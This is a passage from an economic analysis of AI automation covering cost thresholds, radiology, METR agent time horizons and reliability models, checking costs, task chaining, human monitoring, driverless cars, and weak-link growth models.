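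In this example, a tool almost identical to the successful one earns nothing, which is what Eliezer Yudkowsky expects of systems just short of a threshold. But a firm with a more valuable product would have rented the tools earlier, and a firm with a less valuable product would wait until the tools were cheaper. Total spending across many firms could therefore rise fairly smoothly, even though each firm switches all at once. Total spending would rise sharply only if many firms had nearly the same threshold.

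Adoption can also happen in jumps for other reasons. In the model in *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, people get better at one task by doing related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing them for the practice. Automating the rest adds more, because workers then no longer need the practice. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives a similar result from the order in which workers do their tasks.

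Gans and Goldfarb argue that partial automation can also raise labor income, because better work on the automated tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They therefore expect standard measures of "exposure", which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI could affect, to overstate job losses. Gans adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once employers can credibly threaten to automate the whole job, because the worker contributes more than before but the employer has an alternative to hiring them.

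### What the last few percent cost

A firm deciding how much of a task to automate also has to consider what the AI costs. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied this choice for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In their model, if a firm pays W for a task, the cost after adopting AI is

(1 − δr) × W + K,

where δ is the share of the task that computer vision could in principle do, r is the share of that labor it actually replaces, and K is the cost of building and running the system. Greater accuracy raises r, but it also raises K, and K climbs steeply as the system approaches human accuracy.

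Suppose that a manufacturer spends $1 million a year on inspectors who check parts by eye. An AI system that replaces 90 percent of this labor costs $200,000 a year, and one that replaces all of it costs $500,000. Partial automation costs $300,000 in total, including the remaining inspectors, so the manufacturer chooses it over full automation. Now suppose that ten such manufacturers share one system, and that serving the extra nine costs nothing. Partial automation then costs the group $1.2 million a year, because each manufacturer still pays $100,000 for inspectors. Full automation still costs $500,000, so it is now the cheaper option, although the technology is the same.

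To estimate how costs rise, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 settings, varying the amount of data, length of training, model size and number of categories. On a task with two categories, such as sound and faulty parts, a small system could replace about 80 percent of the human work. A system with four times the data, five times the training and twenty times the size could replace 91 percent. With 500 categories, the same increases raised the share from 35 to 75 percent. The researchers combined these results with a survey of 3,778 people about the accuracy that 420 visual tasks require.

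Li and colleagues estimate that if every firm has to build its own system, automation is worthwhile for 10.8 percent of the pay for work that computer vision could do. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. If one system can serve everyone in the economy who does the same task, automation is worthwhile for 99.6 percent, and full automation alone accounts for 95.8 percent. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, rather than a stage on the way to full automation. From their figures, this seems to hold mainly when firms cannot share systems.

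General-purpose AI models, which developers train once and rent to many customers, resemble the shared case, but adapting them to a particular business can still be expensive. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a bakery with five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients is about 6 percent of their work, so a camera system that did all of it would save only about $14,000 a year. An industrial bakery could spread the same setup costs over many more workers. The article draws on an earlier cost model, in which even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work by building its own systems.

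Li and colleagues consider only savings on labor, and hold wages and the amount of work fixed. They also assume that a firm can save money by automating any fraction of a worker's time. They estimate that computer vision could take over 14 percent of the working time of lifeguards, ski patrols and similar workers, but a pool that needs one lifeguard will still have to pay for one. Computer vision is also a small part of the economy, and even when everyone shares systems, the work worth automating with it accounts for less than 4 percent of all pay in the United States.

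In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) use similar data to project how computer vision will spread as computing becomes cheaper. They expect 23 percent of American firms, employing 60 percent of workers, to use it for automation by 2035. Large firms adopt first because they can spread the fixed cost of training a model over more work. Differences in scale explain about 63 percent of the variation across tasks in AI's advantage over people. In their projection, workers' share of income falls at first, then recovers because AI becomes a poorer substitute for the remaining human work.

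An earlier draft by Lashkari and colleagues estimated that falling computing costs would raise output by about 7 percent by 2075. Christiano's four-year doubling would require more than twice that growth in a single year. However, language models can do a much wider range of work and could have a much larger effect.

### Does the value jump at 100 percent?

An AI system that does a fraction p of a job makes a worker at most 1/(1 − p) times as productive, and this has no upper limit as p approaches 1. A system that does 99 percent of the job makes the worker at most 100 times as productive, while one that does all of it means output is no longer limited by the worker. This seems to suggest that most of the value comes from automating the last of the human work.

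Christiano answered this objection in *Takeoff speeds*. He expects that people will be adding only modestly to a process's output by the time they leave it completely, rather than holding it back until then. The formula divides tasks into those AI does instantly and those it cannot do at all, but in practice AI may do the last task slowly or badly before it does it well. Suppose a person needs an hour for the last task and AI needs two, so the firm keeps the person. When a better version needs an hour, replacing the person doesn't change the pace of the work, and when a later version needs half an hour, the pace doubles. Output rises quickly as AI improves, but it doesn't jump when the person is replaced.

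The answer fails if no intermediate version exists. Suppose that AI does everything in one minute except the last task, which it cannot do at all and which takes a person an hour. Each case then takes 61 minutes. If the next version does the last task in a minute, each case takes two minutes, and the firm can handle about 30 times as many. The same jump occurs if AI could already do the last task but the law required a person to do it until now, or if even a slightly unreliable version was too dangerous to use. In O-ring production, an AI that does the last task at a quality of 0.5 halves the value of an otherwise perfect product, so a firm may have no use for it until it is nearly as good as a person.

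Costs can also fall suddenly where firms cannot pool the remaining work. Imas compares two companies that could each spend $10 million on automating a task. In one, it is a worker's last remaining task, so automating it saves the whole salary. In the other, the worker has 19 other tasks and stays on the payroll. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, who mainly drive, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight distinct tasks, even though consultants rank higher on measures of AI exposure.

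A reader of Imas's essay concluded from this that companies may have little reason to invest until outside developers have automated all but one of a job's tasks, and that the job could then disappear overnight. Until then, the worker would become steadily more valuable. But output need not jump when the job disappears. If the worker was doing the last task adequately, the company makes much the same product the next day at a lower cost. The saving depends on whether the company was still paying a full salary for a small part of the work.

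High pay in the remaining jobs is therefore poor evidence that people will stay essential. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy close to full automation and finds that total labor income can collapse because so few jobs remain, even if average pay in them holds steady or rises.

### Radiology

Radiologists have been the usual test case since 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would soon replace them. *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*, from Faster, Please!, reports that he expected this to happen within five years, and that the Mayo Clinic has since increased its number of radiologists by 55 percent. About 37,500 radiologists were practicing in the United States at the time of a 2025 workforce study, according to the television station WFTV, and roughly half of the openings in 2023 went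 unfilled.

Radiologists' pay has risen too. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* puts their average pay at $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) gives a higher average of $571,000 for American radiologists in 2025. An analysis of 4,333 job listings from early 2026, described in Carey's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, found that standard daytime jobs paid around $500,000.

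These figures refute Hinton's forecast, but they are weak evidence of what happens when AI automates 90 percent of a job, because interpreting images takes up only 36 percent of radiologists' time, according to Slashdot. They spend most of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administration. Even if AI did all the interpreting and nobody checked it, the speed-up would be 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6. If checking took a fifth of the time that interpreting used to take, the speed-up would be about 1.4.

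Actual use falls well short of that. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 radiology models, but only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. Some models lost up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital. Li and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not always improve their diagnoses. The predictions helped only when radiologists could combine them with what else they knew about the patient.

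Gans uses radiology to illustrate the focus mechanism, since a radiologist with fewer routine scans to sort can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. This may already be happening in some hospitals, but unfilled jobs and growing demand for scans are enough to explain the rise in pay, even without AI. The workforce study projected 47,000 radiologists by 2055, an increase of about 25 percent, while demand for imaging is expected to grow by as much as 27 percent.

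A system that did all the interpreting, with the same amount of checking, would save about 29 percent of radiologists' time. At 2025 staffing and pay, that time is worth roughly $6 billion a year in the United States, before the cost of the AI. If hospitals could pool the remaining work, the country could meet the demand projected for 2055 with about 34,000 radiologists, fewer than it has now. Until the shortage ends, hospitals would probably use the saved time to see more patients rather than cut staff.

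## How reliable must each step be before a worker can be removed?

Hospitals that use AI to interpret scans still pay radiologists to check the results, which takes up part of the time the AI saves. An employer can stop checking, and perhaps do without the worker, only if the AI rarely makes mistakes that matter. The more steps the AI has to get right in a row, the more reliable each step must be.

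### Compounding errors

Suppose a piece of work has n steps, the AI gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the AI gets every step right with probability pⁿ. The O-ring model of production multiplies the qualities of the steps in the same way.

| Reliability of each step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
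|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An AI that makes one mistake in a hundred steps fails at nearly two thirds of hundred-step jobs. To complete 99 percent of them, it can make only one mistake in ten thousand steps.

These figures are too pessimistic for an AI that corrects its own mistakes. If it corrects nine out of ten, a step that was 99 percent reliable becomes 99.9 percent reliable, and success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. A coding agent can often find and fix its mistakes by running the program and reading the error messages. It is less likely to discover that it misunderstood what the customer wanted.

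### A half-life for AI agents

Real work rarely divides into equal steps that anyone can count, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated each AI agent's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

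An employer who wants to remove a worker needs to know how long a task the agent can complete nearly every time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate this. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent's hazard rate, the chance that it fails at the next step given that it has not failed so far, stays constant throughout a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

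P = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50 percent time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, which is why Ord calls h a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving for t gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability P:

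t = h × ln P / ln 0.5.

If an agent completes tasks of length h half the time, it could complete tasks about a seventh as long with 90 percent reliability, and about a seventieth as long with 99 percent. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the length by ten. For example, an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 90 percent reliability, and tasks of about nine minutes with 99 percent.

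The model also implies a delay between when an agent can sometimes do a task and when it can do it dependably. A seventyfold increase in the horizon takes about six doublings. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, 99 percent reliability at a given task length would arrive about four years after 50 percent reliability. If they double every 3.6 months, as more recent results suggest, the delay is less than two years. During that time a firm can use the agent for the task but has to keep checking its work.

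Ord's model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number, but it overestimated success on short tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15. The gap was wider for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, while Ord's model predicts 44 minutes at 80 percent.

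People did not fit the model either. They succeeded at about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them a less than 1 percent chance of completing a 12-hour task, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, but noted that the same pattern would appear if METR had combined the results of stronger and weaker workers.

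### When the hazard rate falls

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model he tested, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but their k had hardly changed.

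A lower k raises an agent's success rate on tasks longer than its 50 percent horizon and reduces it on shorter ones. On tasks four times as long as the horizon, an agent succeeds 6 percent of the time if k is 1 and 20 percent of the time if k is 0.6. The table shows the effect on shorter tasks for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours.

| Success rate required | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
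|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The bottom row is too uncertain to rely on. METR's usual curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. He slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that horizons at 99 percent are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them. Estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

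A falling hazard rate may reflect a mix of easy and almost impossible tasks rather than agents becoming more careful as they work. An agent fails early at the almost impossible tasks, so the attempts that last longer are mostly at easy ones, and the average hazard rate falls even if the rate on each task is constant. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has evidence of such a mix. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could tell these groups apart in advance could hand over the first group regardless of the agent's average reliability across all the tasks.

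### The latest horizons

Measured horizons have grown quickly since Ord's first essay. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR published its latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

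| Model | METR's estimate added | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The individual figures are less certain than the trend. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough to test it. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January, only 31 took people eight hours or longer, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer tasks, but most of the human times for them are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long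 people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The same proportional increase in human time does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take half an hour, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

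The kind of work matters at least as much. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. The people who attempt them have little background, as a new employee or freelancer would, so an experienced member of staff might finish a two-hour task much faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but from different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. In November, METR also had models design tests of AI for its researchers to use. According to Faisal, none was good enough, but the best came close, whereas a year earlier every model had been far below the required standard.

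AI companies' records of their own work give much shorter horizons than benchmark scores do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their staff gave to AI. At 80 percent success, it estimated horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models, converted from benchmark scores into METR's measure, were 33 and 41 times as long.

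OpenAI's agents do better than one might expect from those 16 minutes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's data, that they complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If the typical length of these tasks is three hours, a Weibull curve through both points has a k of about 0.5. This is close to Hamilton's estimate and means the agents can sometimes do half a day's work but are not dependable for half an hour. Results also vary by type of work. The agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs AI models. A manager could therefore stop supervising the checks much sooner than the coding.

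### What an unreliable agent is worth

An agent that fails half the time can still save money, provided that someone can tell when it has failed. Let a be the cost of an attempt, c the cost of checking the result and P the chance of success. If the firm keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, it needs 1/P attempts on average, so the expected cost of each success is

(a + c)/P.

If an attempt costs $5, checking it costs $20, and half of attempts succeed, each success costs $50. If a person would charge $150 for the same work, the agent saves $100 per success and would break even at a success rate of one in six. Most of the cost is checking, so halving the cost of checking would save $20 per success, while making attempts free would save $10.

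The formula assumes that the checker catches every error, that failed attempts do no harm and that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. At a success rate of one half, there is on average one failure for every success, so the advantage disappears if each failure causes $100 of damage before anyone stops it. An agent can fail harmlessly when drafting a contract, but it may do damage when it sends emails to customers or changes a live database.

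If the checker overlooks one bad result in ten, the firm accepts 55 percent of attempts. Each accepted result costs about $45 on average, and one in 11 is wrong. If the person never made mistakes, the agent would be cheaper only if each overlooked error cost less than $1,150. In bookkeeping, a firm might find such an error at the end of the month and correct it for a few dollars, but an error in the design of a bridge could cost far more than the whole fee.

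The assumption that attempts are independent is the hardest to defend, because GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Suppose it always succeeds at another third and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its first attempt at a randomly chosen task then has a 50 percent chance of success. If that attempt fails, the task is probably one GPT-5 cannot do, and a second attempt has only a one in six chance. At that rate, the firm does no better by having GPT-5 try again than by giving the task to a person.

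The firm can still gain by trying once. It spends $25 on the attempt and the check, then pays a person $150 in the half of cases where the agent fails, for an average of $100 per task. One attempt is worthwhile whenever the success rate, P, times $150 exceeds $25, so P must again be above one in six. Repeated failures therefore reduce the saving without changing the success rate at which the agent becomes worth using. But the firm now needs someone who can do the hardest half of the tasks, so it can remove the worker only if it can hire that person by the hour.

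Checking only at the end becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. Suppose the $150 task takes a person two hours and the agent has a constant hazard rate and a two-hour horizon. The agent then succeeds on an eight-hour task one time in 16. Each attempt costs $20 and each check another $20, so a success costs $640, more than the $600 a person would charge. If the firm splits the work into four parts and checks each one, it pays $50 per part, or $200 in total. Splitting it into eight parts raises the total to about $255, because the extra checks cost more than they save. Splitting the work helps only if someone can judge each part before the rest is finished.

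### Where to put the checks

Checking AI's work too often wastes the worker's time, but checking it too rarely lets errors spoil long stretches of work. Mert Demirer and his colleagues study this tradeoff in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a firm divides production into steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also let AI do several consecutive steps while a person checks only the last result, which the economists call an AI chain.

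They give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps as one chain, the data scientist reads only the report. Fetching the data then adds nothing to the time needed to check each attempt, though it gives the AI another chance to fail. If t is the time needed to request and check the final result, and q₁ to qₙ are the AI's chances of success at each step, the expected time for the chain is

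t/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

It can therefore make sense to give the AI a step that the worker does better, because doing the step by hand would break the chain and require another check.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take five minutes by hand and one minute to check. AI always succeeds at five of them but succeeds at the other five only one time in ten. If easy and hard steps alternate, the worker checks each easy one separately and does the hard ones by hand, which takes 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, a single one-minute check covers all of them and the job takes 26 minutes. Counting the steps that AI can do would miss this difference. Demirer and his colleagues compare preparing a lecture, where research, slides and examples come in one block, with tutoring, where the same activities alternate with questions to the student.

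Chains of steps also explain why AI can improve for a while without affecting a job and then change the whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take six minutes by hand, and that requesting and checking the AI's work takes eight minutes however many steps it covers. Using the AI for a single step would take two minutes longer than doing it by hand, even if the AI never failed. How many steps the worker should hand over at once depends on how reliable the AI is at each step.

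| AI's success rate per step | Fastest arrangement | Worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | all ten steps by hand | 60 minutes |
| 75% | all ten steps by hand | 60 minutes |
| 80% | two chains of five steps | 49 minutes |
| 85% | two chains of five steps | 36 minutes |
| 90% | one chain of ten steps | 23 minutes |
| 99% | one chain of ten steps | 9 minutes |

Raising the reliability of each step from 70 to 75 percent saves no time. At about 76 percent, chains become worthwhile and most of the manual work disappears. At about 87 percent, one long chain replaces the two shorter ones. But the time saved does not jump at these points. When the firm switches from two chains to one, for example, both arrangements take 32 minutes. A job can therefore change suddenly while the time it takes falls gradually, unless reorganizing is so expensive that the firm waits for a large saving before switching.

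A chain of AI steps can also remove a worker when it spans two jobs. In the economists' example of three tasks, three specialists cost 9 units without handover costs and 18.5 with them. Merging the first two jobs saves a handover but requires a more skilled worker, so the total falls only to 18. If AI takes over the steps on both sides of a handover, one person may be able to check the combined result, and the firm would then no longer need the second specialist.

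To test the model, the researchers combined descriptions of tasks in American occupations with people's judgments of which tasks AI could help with. They used data from Anthropic to identify the tasks for which people actually used AI, and a GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in order. The results agreed with three of the model's predictions:

- Steps done by AI tended to come next to each other rather than being scattered through the workflow.
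- Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, those whose suitable steps were more scattered used AI for a substantially smaller share of their work.
- When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do the step where it also did the neighboring ones.

The last comparison is the most informative because it holds the kind of step roughly constant, but it cannot show that neighboring steps cause the difference. People in some occupations may use AI more for everything. The order of the steps is also model-generated and may not match how people work. The evidence supports the idea that AI spreads through adjacent tasks, but it does not show firms crossing a threshold and reorganizing.

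### People as monitors

All these calculations rely on someone to check the AI's work, and people are bad at some kinds of checking. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who often ends up watching a machine that hardly ever fails. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down the readings did not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

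The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest. Skills fade without practice, and understanding what a process is doing takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching may have to act at once. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

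Her argument means that reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10 percent of its results and an alert reviewer catches nine tenths of them, so 1 percent of the results are wrong after review. A newer version makes errors in only 2 percent, but the reviewer has grown used to good work and catches only half, so 1 percent are still wrong. The firm has bought a much better AI, but its reviewed results are no more reliable and it is still paying for the reviewer.

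This applies most directly to continuous monitoring. Someone who reviews a finished report can take a break, work through a checklist or recalculate a sample of the figures, and a firm can plant known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. But Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because people cannot make them well enough, a person may be unable to tell which decisions are right. The firm then has to test the AI's results another way, such as by checking whether a program runs or a customer pays.

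### Driverless cars

Driving has all these difficulties: mistakes can kill, a crash can't be undone, and the person watching may have only a second to react. People still buy partial automation for comfort and safety. Driver assistance steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, and it can sell with a fairly high error rate because the driver can correct its mistakes. More advanced systems let the driver look away until the car signals them to take over, which creates the problem Bainbridge described.

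Removing the driver requires far greater reliability. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road, or nearly three million hours at 30 miles an hour. To be 95 percent confident that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take almost five years to cover that distance, so companies also study minor crashes and simulated journeys. These provide evidence sooner but are less informative about the rarest and worst failures.

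A company can make the task easier by restricting where its cars operate and designing them to stop safely in situations they can't handle. Suppose one car needs a person to grab the wheel immediately once every 1,000 hours. It still needs a driver, at perhaps $25 an hour. Another car needs advice every two hours, 500 times as often, but can wait for it by the side of the road. If each request takes three minutes, one person in an office could help 20 such cars and be busy only half the time. At the same wage, that would cost $1.25 per car per hour.

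Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, took this approach. It tested for years with people behind the wheel, then opened a paid driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. It later expanded to other American cities. Remote staff can send guidance when a car signals for it, but the car drives itself. A car that still needed a driver was useful mainly for testing, and Waymo could not save the driver's wages until the car could travel alone. The car did not have to work everywhere, though, since a taxi that works in only one city can still carry paying passengers there.

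But stopping is not always harmless. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

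## Do the tasks left to people hold back the whole economy?

A driverless taxi still depends on people to clean it, repair it and maintain the roads. If rides became almost free, a shortage of these people could limit how many rides a city had. Some economists expect AI to affect the whole economy in a similar way. They argue that as long as people do some of the essential tasks, even unlimited output of all the others can raise total output by only a limited amount. They use the term "weak link" for an essential task whose low output limits the total.

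The history of computing gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s (in an article described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, much as it has since 1870.

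### The gain from unlimited output

The usual model combines the outputs of many tasks, Y₁ to Yₙ, into total output Y:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements and the exponents are negative. At σ = 0.5, for example, the equation becomes

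1/Y = 1/Y₁ + … + 1/Yₙ.

If the output of the first task grows without limit, 1/Y₁ shrinks to zero and total output rises, but total output stays finite because of the other terms. If the output of every task except one grew without limit, total output would equal the output of that remaining task.

The size of the gain depends on how much of national income the improved tasks earned beforehand. In a competitive economy, each term's fraction of the sum equals that task's share of income. When tasks with a combined share s reach unlimited output, their terms disappear and the sum falls to 1 − s of what it was. If nothing else changes, total output rises by the factor

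(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s), the same factor by which a worker speeds up when AI instantly does a fraction s of the job.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, applied the formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. The table shows what total output would be multiplied by if a larger share of the economy became free and unlimited.

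| Income share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 100 million |

For tasks that earn 30 percent of income, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 turns a gain of 43 percent into a fourfold increase. At σ = 1, unlimited output of even one task would make total output infinite. Forecasts of AI's effects that use this formula therefore depend mostly on the value chosen for σ. In an example from Charles Jones's article, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. That matches the table's figure for σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, GDP would double.

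### Choosing a value for σ

Nobody has directly measured σ for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labor. In their model, σ can't be higher than this elasticity, because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines. One review of many such estimates arrived at 0.3, and other recent studies range from 0.4 to 0.7, so a σ of 0.8 looks too high.

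They also cite firms' spending on computers. The share of business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, although computing power kept growing enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. However, those computers could do only certain tasks, and σ may differ for a change far larger than any in the data.

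The formula also leaves people where they are. It gives unlimited output to some tasks and keeps the workers and machines in all the others fixed, so the people who used to do the automated tasks add nothing. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and work just as productively there, each remaining task would get 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and machines. Total output would rise by that factor as well, for a combined gain of

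(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

For software the difference is only about two percentage points. It is much larger in another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, in which AI takes over cognitive work that earns a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, they find that GDP would rise by less than a fifth. If everyone whose work AI took over became equally productive elsewhere, GDP would rise by 78 percent. Few accountants could quickly become electricians or nurses, so the lower figure may be closer for the first few years, and the higher one after people have had time to retrain.

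Jones and Tonetti's software example also covers only the tasks software already does. If programs cost nothing to write, firms would use them for more of the tasks people do today, and s would grow. The speed at which machines take over new tasks may therefore matter more than how well they do their current ones.

### Seventy years of automation

By 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones had made an earlier version of the weak-link argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They built on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to become a smaller part of the economy, while industries that improve slowly become a larger part. Food is cheap because farms are so productive, and people spend most of the money this saves them on other things.

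In one version of the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the economy approaches full automation but never reaches it. Growth does not explode, and machines' share of income levels off at about a third. People still earn the other two thirds, even when they do only a tiny part of the work, because their tasks are essential and scarce.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this process in American data. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch itself saves nothing, since at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. They therefore divide the growth of productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) into two parts:

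productivity growth = improvement shared by all tasks + machines' share of income × extra improvement of machines.

In the private business sector, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and machines and other capital earned about 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Multiplying that by 35 percent gives at least 1.26 points a year, slightly more than total productivity growth, so the improvement shared by all tasks was about zero or slightly negative.

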